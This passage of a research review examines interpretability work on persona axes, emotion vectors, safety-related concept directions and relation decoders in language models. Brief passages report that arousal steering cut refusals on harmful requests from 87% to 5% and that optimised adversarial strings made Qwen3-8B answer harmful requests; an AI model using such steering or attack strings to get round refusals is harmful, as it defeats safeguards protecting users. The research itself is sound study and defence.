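A skeptic could say Lu and colleagues found the Assistant at the end of the main axis (PC1) because of how they built the family. A language model helped write the role list, which includes many office jobs and many fantastical beings, such as ghosts and leviathans. A list with fewer of either might have a different PC1.

A more specific worry is that many roles contributed both a full and a partial role-play vector. In Qwen, 275 roles produced 463 vectors, so at least 188 roles contributed both. The two versions differ in whether the model still presents itself as an AI. The family therefore repeats the contrast between the Assistant and other characters at least 188 times, and PC1 was almost certain to reflect it. Repeating the analysis on the full role-play vectors alone would show how much this matters.

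Lu and colleagues have two answers. First, they left the default Assistant's average out of the vectors used to compute PC1, so it did not have to fall at the very end. Second, the trait vectors involve no split between full and partial role-play, yet their PC1 also looks like a scale of similarity to the Assistant. The second answer is weaker than it seems, because the Assistant is already calm and methodical. For many traits, one prompt therefore describes roughly the default and the other a departure from it, so subtracting one from the other puts the default into the vector again.

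The axis may also have a broader meaning than its name suggests. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between Assistant and role-play activations, but only as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique" direction for the Assistant. In that study, some sparse autoencoder features that pushed a model between answering as the Assistant and telling a story also moved it along the scale. Perhaps the axis partly separates fiction from everything else, which would explain why bards and ghosts are so far from the Assistant.

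The persona components account for 19% to 34% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat. Lu and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that the rest concerns the content and syntax of the responses. This limited coverage doesn't refute a claim about how characters differ, but it does rule out the stronger claim that these few axes organise most of what the model represents. The counts of 4 to 19 components also need a baseline in which the researcher shuffles responses among roles, and Lu and colleagues don't report one.

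The best evidence against the charge of construction comes from base models, which have only been pre-trained. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the role-play responses and recomputed the components. The first three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained version. However, the post-trained model had written the responses, so the shared structure could have come from the text. The corresponding role vectors had cosines above 0.99, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the vectors were not centered.

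A steering experiment by Lu and colleagues gives better evidence. They took the axis from post-trained models and added it to base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 as these completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the completions describe more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The base models had not been trained to play the Assistant, so the direction must already have meant something like "helpful professional" before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports this. Vectors for individual character traits appeared very early in pre-training, and vectors from a base model still steered its post-trained versions.

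These results make it unlikely that post-training created the axis, but it may not have been the main axis beforehand. Later training can also change how many axes there are. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on insecure code lowered the participation ratio of its persona vectors (their effective number of dimensions), especially near the output, although each condition had only one training run.

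### Character traits without the Assistant

A family that leaves out the default Assistant would be a cleaner test. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built one in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, using 385 trait scales with opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. They told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to everyday scenarios as a fictional character from one pole ("You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning"), then as a character from the other. Each trait vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two poles, so both sides of the subtraction come from role-play.

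PC1 explained 37% of the variance and PC2 22%, while the third component explained less than 10%. The participation ratio was 5.16, though explaining 90% of the variance took 21 components. PC1 separates knowledgeable, precise and diligent characters from ignorant, vague and lazy ones, and PC2 separates warm and kind characters from cold and cruel ones. In 1968, the psychologist Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same two axes, one intellectual and one social, in people's judgments of which trait words belong together.

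Geng and colleagues also compared the model directly with 3.4 million volunteers who had rated fictional characters on the same scales in an online quiz. Two traits count as similar in the quiz data if the same characters score high on both, and in the model if their vectors correlate. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two similarity measures correlated at 0.765. Shuffling the traits 10,000 times gave correlations around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Leaving out pairs within groups of near-synonyms lowered the original correlation only to 0.708.

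Part of the match may come from the choice of characters. Geng and colleagues used the volunteers' ratings to choose the characters the model played at each pole. If people rate the same characters as both warm and kind, the model plays those characters for both scales, and the two vectors are similar for that reason alone. With prompts that named only the trait, most of the agreement remained, though the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 scales that allowed the comparison. Some of that drop could be noise, since the model often declined to act out bad traits without a character to play.

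The study supports the idea of a few axes better than it supports the Assistant's special place on them. Its PC1 resembles the trait PC1 of Lu and colleagues, with methodical characters at one end and careless ones at the other. Similar word lists can't establish that the two are the same direction, but if they are, the main axis may be one of seriousness or competence, and the Assistant may lie at its end because developers trained it to be serious and competent. Removing PC1 from every vector still left a correlation of 0.614 with the human ratings, so much of the shared structure lies outside the main axis. Geng and colleagues studied a single model and did not test whether it uses these axes when it writes.

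### Several directions for one character

Averaging 1,200 responses into one vector discards whatever varies within a role. Malik and ElSherief (2026) argue in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* that a single direction per persona misses the persona's finer traits. They use "persona" broadly, and their six cases include writing with emojis, answering in Chinese, sounding frustrated and refusing requests.

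For each persona they recorded activations on 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction to adopt it. They then applied iterative nullspace projection until a new probe could no longer tell the two sets apart. The removed directions span the persona subspace, and what remains is the content. At a chosen layer they split h into these two parts and rescale one of them:

new h = content part + β × persona part

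Setting β to 1 leaves the model unchanged, while larger values should strengthen the persona and smaller ones should weaken it. In Llama 3 8B, using the subspace to turn down the emoji persona lowered its score by 54%, compared with 17% for a single difference-in-means vector. For the Indian-culture persona, the subspace lowered the score by 79%, while the single vector had almost no effect. But the single vector did better on refusal (22% against 4%) and slightly better on Chinese (51% against 44%).

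It isn't clear that the extra directions explain the subspace method's advantage. The subspace method multiplies whatever persona signal is present, while the standard method adds a fixed amount, and Malik and ElSherief attribute the advantage to this difference. Testing a method that rescales along a single direction would separate the two explanations. Even if representing a persona does take several directions, that wouldn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because hundreds of such subspaces could still share a few axes, and six personas are too few to tell whether they do.

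Other work also uses more than one axis. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a persona vector distinct from both the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) trains probes on the first three persona components.

### Persona space and the number of minds

Philosophers have also taken an interest in these axes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would be the mind if a language model had one. Candidates include the model itself and the model as it runs in one conversation. But the model's character can change drastically within a conversation, so that the same system expresses different beliefs and values. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates based on personas. Under the first, a new mind begins whenever a conversation moves into a different region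 of persona space. Under the second, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever a given persona is active, so many conversations can share it.

Both proposals need regions with boundaries as well as a few axes, because on a smooth continuum any division into minds would be arbitrary. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, and they accept that low dimensionality doesn't supply the boundaries. For those they point to characters that models seem to settle into, such as the Assistant and an "evil" persona that emerges after fine-tuning on quite different kinds of harmful advice. The drift results are a difficulty for this argument, because if the latest user message largely determines a model's position, the model doesn't stay in one region for long.

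They also ran two small experiments with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious. In the first, they capped the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing. Its position on the axis while it read the user's messages was almost the same as without capping, which suggests that during reading the axis tracks the user instead of the model's own character. In the second, they edited the attention keys and values stored for the model's own past replies, shifting them toward the Assistant by about 15%. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The written conversation was identical in both cases, so the model's character depended partly on its stored activations.

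## Vectors for emotions and for 1,036 concepts, and how far they agree across models

If language models in general organise concepts along the same few axes, those axes should appear in other models too. The main axis of the character vectors recurred in three models, but the researchers named it only after seeing which characters lay at its ends. Emotions allow a stricter test, because psychologists named their main axes long before language models existed. People's ratings of emotion words vary mainly in valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (excited or calm). "Serene" and "ecstatic" are both pleasant, for example, but only "ecstatic" is high in arousal.

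### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 short stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. Then they

- averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent;
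- averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions;
- found the principal components that held half the variance of activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed them from every emotion vector.

The second step centers the set of emotion vectors. The third removes directions along which activations vary even without emotion, and the main findings held when this step was skipped. Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so differences in topic can't explain the differences between the vectors.

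At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, PC1 accounted for 26% of the variance and PC2 for 15%. Sofroniew and colleagues interpreted them using ratings from a 1977 study by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, which covers 45 of the 171 emotions. Positions on PC1 correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and those on PC2 with the arousal ratings at 0.66. PC1 runs from panic to optimism, and PC2 from serene states to angry and playful ones. The ratings weren't used to compute the components, so this match is better evidence of what the components represent than a name chosen afterward.

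Sofroniew and colleagues nevertheless call the geometry "not particularly surprising" and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words, might show something similar.

Their other tests show that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers. The vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state for any character, including the Assistant.

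They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank lower (−0.74). They then steered the model with one emotion vector at a time on half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how strongly the vector's activation had correlated with the ratings without steering.

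This shows that the vectors affect behavior, but not that the axes do. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ in valence, so one valence direction might explain most of the 35 effects. Removing PC1 from each vector before steering would test that.

### Valence and arousal in other models

The closest replication, Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), applies the same procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) extends the replication to six Gemma 2 models, the base and post-trained versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

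Other researchers changed more of the procedure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine stories per emotion, with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote one set of stories and read both sets. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from 211,225 text samples that people had labeled with 27 emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images, using three models that handle both text and images.

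| Study | Models | Emotions | Variance on leading components | Correlation of PC1 with valence | Correlation of PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 26%, 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, first study | Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | 27%, 13%, 12% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, follow-up | Six Gemma 2 models | 171 | 27–32%, 13–14% | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
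| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | — | 0.72–0.83 (best layers) | 0.17–0.45 (best layers) |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | — | 0.89 (best layer) | 0.54 (best single component) |
| Xing and colleagues | Three vision-language models | 6 | 55–75% on the first two | 0.90 (median) | 0.58 (median) |

Valence appears in every study, including in base models, so post-training can't be its only source. But it isn't always on PC1. When Gemma-4-E4B processed the stories written by Apertus, the correlation between PC1 and valence peaked at 0.79 about a third of the way through the model, fell to almost zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2. At the two-thirds depth that Sofroniew and colleagues used, valence would have seemed absent. Yet the arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly similar from layer to layer (CKA of at least 0.73), so PC1 may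 have come to reflect another difference between the stories while valence remained in the vectors.

Arousal is less reliable. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because the match depends on the list of emotions and the layer, even though the correlation of 0.67 for Gemma 2 27B almost equals the original 0.66. With components recomputed from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer aligned best with PC2 in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal. Before layer 27 of 46, arousal also aligned better with PC1 or PC3 than with PC2.

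Much of this is because PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a small change in the family can rotate them into each other. Using both together raised the correlation with arousal from 0.67 to 0.75. Arousal is therefore present in the family, but "the arousal axis" is too strong a name for PC2. In the smallest Gemma 2 base model, moving from layer 17 to layer 18 raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, an increase nearly as large as the difference between the smallest and largest base models.

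The arousal correlations also depend on which stories are used. Both models that van der Ben and colleagues studied had correlations above 0.40 on stories by Gemma-4-E4B, but no higher than 0.21 on stories by Apertus. The researchers suggest that the Gemma stories contain more cues to how intense an emotion is.

The results from six emotions look stronger than they are. Once centered, six vectors span at most five dimensions, so the first two components would hold 40% of the variance even if it were spread evenly. Xing and colleagues give this 40% as a reference for the 55–75% they found in the first two components. The right baseline is probably higher than 40%, as with larger families.

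Six points are also very few for a correlation. Two unrelated lists of six normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.35 in absolute value about half the time, at least 0.58 almost a quarter of the time, and at least 0.90 less than 2% of the time. A correlation as large as the median for valence would therefore be notable even in a single model, but one as large as the median for arousal would not.

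### Steering along valence and arousal

A combination of components may capture arousal even when no single one does. Sun and colleagues asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, to predict the ratings from a combination of components. In Llama 3.1 8B, combining components raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.89 to 0.97 for valence and from 0.54 to 0.87 for arousal.

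Some of that improvement is automatic, because the fit can combine several components to match only 27 emotions. A better test used 44,728 words that people had rated. The correlation with those ratings was up to 0.71 for the fitted valence direction, but no more than 0.23 for the arousal direction. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker arousal correlation to missing context, since a word on its own gives little information about how agitated someone is.

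Both directions still affect what the model writes. Sun and colleagues steered Llama on 130 emotionally neutral prompts and had another model score the responses from 1 to 5.

| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| More unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Higher arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Lower arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

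Making the text more pleasant raised arousal almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did, so the two axes control aspects of emotion that are only partly separable. Sun and colleagues, who conclude that these aspects are separable, point out that people also rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing.

Arousal steering also changed how often the model refused requests. Lowering arousal raised refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Raising arousal cut refusals from 87% to 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Sun and colleagues propose that this happens because words that begin refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different region of the valence–arousal plane from words such as "sure", so steering changes which of them the model is likely to produce.

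Nine random controls had no systematic effect. This is puzzling for the three that used directions within the valence–arousal plane, because most directions in that plane have a large arousal component and should also have changed refusals.

### Agreement beyond the first two axes

Two models could share a valence axis and still arrange the emotions differently otherwise. Comparing all the pairwise cosines, as Jeong did for 21 emotions, can detect such differences. In Hollowell's follow-up, the tables of pairwise cosines for 171 emotions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between Gemma 2 models. This score isn't comparable with Jeong's lower ones, which are rank correlations. All six models also come from one developer.

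Hollowell then used the vectors in one model to predict those in another. It fitted a map on four-fifths of the emotions, allowing the map only to rotate the whole set of vectors and rescale it uniformly. It then applied the map to the remaining emotions and checked whether each predicted vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 170. For each of the 15 pairs of models, it predicted one model's vectors from the other's but not the reverse, and the check failed for only one emotion in one pair.

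The models were all given the same stories, which makes the result less impressive. Hollowell repeated the test with stories on 50 topics in one model and on 50 different topics in the other. The maps still worked, but plain word counts, with no language model or fitted map, matched 88% of the emotions correctly, about as well as the models' vectors did.

Part of the shared geometry is present before any layer runs. Hollowell built vectors from the embedding tables, which give each token its fixed starting vector. These vectors correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5, but with arousal ratings at only 0.13 to 0.18. Maps between the tables matched every held-out emotion. So Sofroniew and colleagues' remark about simple embeddings holds up fairly well for valence, but the layers have to build most of the arousal axis. These results don't show whether the rest of the shared geometry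 comes from regularities in the training text.

Xing and colleagues found that different models given the same stories or images had a median rank correlation of 0.95 between their tables of cosines. The median fell to 0.66 when the model stayed the same and the material changed. Much of the disagreement came from RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs for which disgust came out near happiness.

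The same study also has the best evidence that models share more than their inputs. Cosines between the emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL were near zero, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. Xing and colleagues then fitted a map between the models using their activations on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, without any emotion vectors or labels. After mapping, the vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine of 0.47, and the mapped vectors could steer the other model. Both sets of emotion vectors still came from the same faces, but the map was fitted without those faces.

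Agreement also depends on building the vectors the same way. Jeong built one set of vectors from passages that Mistral 7B read and another from passages it wrote, and the two sets' tables of cosines correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Varying eight settings of the writing procedure, including the number of samples and the token position, reduced agreement to 0.02–0.03 in both models. A disagreement between two studies may therefore reflect differences in method more than differences between the models.

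Sharing a geometry also doesn't imply similar behavior. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had similar arrangements of emotions (0.81), but Jeong found them at opposite extremes on tests of compliance. Qwen gave in more easily than Llama on factual questions but followed procedures less consistently.

### 1,036 pairs of opposites

Agreement on emotions might be a special case, because so much human writing is about them. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader set of 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each is paired with an opposite, such as warmth and coldness, or honest goal pursuit and reward hacking (exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task). Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. The total of just over two million stories cost about $500.

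Each vector is the mean activation on stories for a concept minus the mean on stories for its opposite, and both sets of stories use the same opening situations. Scherbakov and colleagues built these vectors in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Stories per side | Median AUC on new stories | Cosine between vectors from separate sets of stories |
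|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of the full set) | — | 0.994–0.995 |

Detecting a concept therefore takes far fewer stories than estimating its direction precisely, which is a concern for smaller studies. Van der Ben and colleagues had nine stories per emotion, so sampling error may explain some of the instability they saw in the valence axis between layers.

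Steering with the vectors also changes model behavior. Scherbakov and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with strings that look like nonsense but were optimized to make it answer harmful requests. Steering against the harmful directions that the attack had activated lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering against random directions lowered it to 0.377. In Llama the score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201.

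Scherbakov and colleagues grouped the vectors with an algorithm that links each one to its nearest neighbours and finds densely connected communities. The communities make sense ("warmth & care", "hiding & deflecting"), but their number depends on the settings, with 30 communities for 30 neighbours and 25 for 15. In Qwen3-8B, the neighbours of "warmth vs coldness" include "empathy vs indifference", at a cosine of 0.94, and "care vs harm", at 0.85. Similarity then declines gradually, with no gap to mark the edge of a group. The median cosine with all the other concepts is 0.16.

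The vectors for warmth and empathy are very close, but they are distinct directions. Scherbakov and colleagues found that, for every concept in all three model families, the distance from its vector to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the distance that sampling error alone would produce. The two vectors may still have the same effects. To find out, one would have to steer with "empathy" and score the output for warmth.

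For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed its cosines with the other 1,035 and compared the lists between models. The lists agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.987. Correlations were lowest for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" (0.868). They conclude that any one of the three models can substitute for the others for broad questions about neighbours and clusters.

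Every model read the same stories, and word counts alone could distinguish the two sides of a typical pair with an AUC of 0.986. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten vectors hardly changed, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 to the originals, though "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. Most of the vectors therefore do not depend on a few telltale words, but they could still depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

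### Whether a broad family needs more directions

Measured by participation ratio, the 1,036 concepts occupy only a few more directions than the 171 emotions. The ratio is 10.3 for the concept pairs in Qwen3-8B, compared with 6.9 to 8.4 for the emotions in the Gemma 2 models and 5.16 for the 385 character traits that Geng and colleagues studied. For 1,036 independent random vectors, it would be about 830. Sampling error can't account for much of the structure, because the two halves of the data agree closely.

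The first six components hold 64% of the total squared length. The same six appear in the same order in Gemma and Llama, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the concepts' positions on them. These are the shares in Llama:

| Component | Share of squared length | A pair that lies far along it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 23% | earning trust vs breaking trust |
| Order and boundaries | 13% | protocols vs improvisation |
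| Authenticity | 10% | authenticity vs inauthenticity |
| Self-expansion | 6% | influence-seeking vs influence-avoidance |
| Epistemic humility | 6% | admitting uncertainty vs feigning certainty |
| Traditionalism | 4% | conformity vs independence |

Scherbakov and colleagues computed these components without centering. That would be a mistake for emotions, but it suits pairs of opposites, because their order is arbitrary. Listing "coldness vs warmth" instead of "warmth vs coldness" reverses the vector, which would change the family's average but has no effect on uncentered components.

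"Valence" may also mean something different here. It separates trust and collaboration from exploitation, rather than cheerful from terrified as in the emotion family. As an outside check, Scherbakov and colleagues built a sentiment direction from one-star and five-star Amazon reviews. Its cosine with the average concept vector, which lies close to the first component, was about 0.3. That is far above chance but leaves over 90% of the direction's squared length unexplained, so liking a product and behaving well are related but lie along different directions.

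The low participation ratio partly reflects the choice of concepts. They fall into 148 classes, with an average of seven pairs each, so many are closely related. Most concern conduct that is good or bad for AI safety, which makes a leading axis from good to bad almost inevitable. A much smaller set can need as many components. The 1,036 concept pairs needed 46 to explain 90% of the variance, while the 200 tools that Wu and colleagues studied needed between 36 and 84, depending on the model.

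The figure of 46 also shows how much the participation ratio leaves out. About a third of the typical concept's squared length lies outside the first six components, and each later component holds less than 2.5% of the total. The difference between warmth and empathy probably lies in those dozens of small components, which Scherbakov and colleagues did not try to name.

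## The view that a family is built from reusable parts: relation decoders and sparse dictionaries

A part is present in some members of a family and absent from the rest, whereas every emotion has some position on the valence axis. "Einstein" might combine "scientist", "German" and "famous person", and "Marie Curie" might reuse "scientist" and "famous person". If families are built this way, each member needs only a few parts, even when the whole family needs thousands.

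Most of the evidence that a family is built from reusable parts comes from collections of relation decoders and from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on vectors instead of raw activations.

### One decoder per relation

When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", about half of its 28 layers do their work after the vector for "Miles Davis" is already rich in facts about him. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether those later layers amount to a single linear map. With s as the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o as the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, their relation decoder is

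o ≈ βWs + b

W is a Jacobian, a table showing how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. W and the constant b are averages over eight example subjects, each computed with the other seven examples in the prompt. The averaged W makes changes in o too small, and β, a number greater than 1, corrects for this.

They scored decoders by faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the decoder and the model have the same top token. For 48% of the 47 relations they tested, the decoder matched GPT-J on most subjects. But for "company CEO", no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Adding only a constant vector to s, as in "king" minus "queen", did worse than the full decoder, so a fixed offset doesn't fully capture these relations.

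A decoder also works in reverse. To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector o′ that the model produces for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the vector for Miles Davis. They used an approximate inverse based on the largest singular values of W because the exact inverse is unstable. When they chose the layer and other settings to make these edits work best, relations with more faithful decoders were also easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings for faithfulness.

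### Compressing 47 decoders

Each decoder for GPT-J contains a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, so 47 decoders contain 788 million. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) found that a collection of decoders can work with less than a thousandth as many.

A stack of 47 matrices is a table with three indices, which mathematicians call an order-3 tensor. A tensor network replaces one big table with several small ones that multiply together. The indices left open for input and output are its legs, and the simpler of the two networks that Christ and colleagues built has three:

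- On the subject leg, a 4,096 × 50 matrix reduces the subject's vector to 50 numbers.
- On the relation leg, a 4,096 × 8 matrix reduces a vector for the relation itself, such as "city in country", to 8 numbers.
- On the object leg, a 50 × 4,096 matrix expands 50 numbers into an output vector, which GPT-J's own output layer turns into a token.

A core table of 50 × 8 × 50 numbers connects the three legs. It is easiest to think of the core as eight matrices, G₁ to G₈, each 50 × 50. If the relation leg produces the numbers a₁ to a₈, the subject's 50 numbers pass through

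a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + a₈G₈

before the object leg expands them. Every decoder in the collection is therefore a mixture of the same eight matrices, and only the proportions differ between relations. The whole network needs

4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 462,368

parameters, about 1,700 times fewer than the stack. (The constant b adds a few more, because the network handles it by attaching an extra entry, always 1, to the subject's vector.) The sizes 50, 8 and 50 are one setting among many. Christ and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 100 on the relation leg and from 10 to 300 on the other two.

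They left GPT-J unchanged and trained the network from scratch to predict the answers, rather than compressing existing Jacobian decoders. Networks with fewer than a million parameters clearly outperformed the 47 Jacobian decoders, which had a mean faithfulness of 0.41.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. Christ and colleagues trained their network on the true answers and redefined faithfulness as agreement with the true answer rather than the model's. The Jacobian decoders were built from eight examples per relation and were meant only to imitate GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues had found that GPT-J got about half of the dataset's facts right, so even a perfect imitation could score badly under the new definition, while a trained network might learn facts that the model gets wrong. The dataset also contains only about 11,000 facts, so the small network has more than 40 parameters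 per fact.

Tests on unseen subjects are a better measure of what the network learned, and they show that it generalises only modestly. On 34 of the original 47 relations, it matched or beat a baseline that always guesses the relation's most common answer. On a larger set of 79 relations, its mean accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the baseline, but it did worse than the baseline on 22 of them.

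As a fairer baseline for the compression, Christ and colleagues also trained a separate low-rank matrix for each relation, using the same answers and objective. The tensor networks still did better for their size, probably because their decoders all share the same 50 input directions and 50 output directions. A rank-one matrix takes 2 × 4,096 numbers, so 47 separate ones take about 385,000. For not much more, the network provides decoders with a rank of up to 50. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the result, because small networks failed to learn even the training facts when Christ and colleagues replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones.

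### Swapping decoders between relations

Christ and colleagues tested what the decoders share by applying each one to the subjects of every other relation, which they call cross-evaluation. The results form a square table with one row per decoder and one column per relation. A decoder for "gender usually associated with this occupation" should fail on university degrees unless it computes something broader than that relation.

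They built the set of 79 relations for this purpose, adding relations that they expected to share a property with existing ones.

| Expected property | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country | landmark in country, food from country | decoders largely interchangeable |
| Antonym | adjective antonym, noun antonym | decoders largely interchangeable |
| Copying | theorem named after mathematician, chip made by company | decoders largely interchangeable |
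| Gender | occupation gender, athlete gender | two separate blocks, one for roles and one for people's names |
| Age | young animal, occupation age | no block |

The decoders for the gender of occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did. Some overlaps had little to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "smallest" and "small" begin with the same token. Christ and colleagues conclude that a decoder extracts a coarse property of the subject, such as an associated country, rather than a particular relation. The same blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

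The two groups that did not turn out as expected make the table more credible, because they show that the blocks don't just reflect how the researchers sorted the relations. But some scores should be compared with a baseline. The gender relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time, and 0.65 is not far above that. The country scores are stronger evidence because there are many more possible answers.

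"Coarse property" also doesn't quite fit the results in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026). They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. A decoder that extracted only "an important city in this country" could not distinguish the capital from the largest city. They split each relation's decoder into its matrix term βWs and its constant b, then combined the constant from one relation with the matrix term from the other. They did the same for 24 athletes, using the sport and the position each one plays.

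| Constant taken from | Correct with its own matrix term | Correct with the other relation's matrix term | Correct with the constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 |
| Position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 |

The constant largely determines which relation the decoder computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject that is useful for both relations. Cross-evaluation swaps the matrix and the constant together, so it can't separate their effects. The evidence is limited to two pairs of relations, but it suggests that the matrix is the reusable part and that a complete decoder is more specific to one relation than Christ and colleagues propose.

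This may also help explain why their network could compress the original 47 relations. They attribute the compression to shared properties, but those relations were mostly distinct and few of their decoders worked on other relations, so something other than interchangeable decoders must be responsible. Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict, without using the relation, how well a decoder would work. They computed average Jacobians for the neutral prompt "X is known for" and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. If decoders mostly read out whatever is already prominent in a subject's vector, even decoders for unrelated relations might read from the same directions.

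The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. It was lowest in GPT-J, where passing the subject's vector straight to the output layer predicted faithfulness slightly better. Rohweder and colleagues also point out a flaw in all of this work: researchers score only the first token of an answer. For the relation "person university", OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a decoder gets full credit for repeating it.

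### Relations the network has never seen

If decoders are mixtures of shared parts, some mixture of the same parts might work for a relation outside the training set. Christ and colleagues held out a quarter of the relations, gave the trained network only the vector for each held-out relation's name or description, and tested the decoder it produced.

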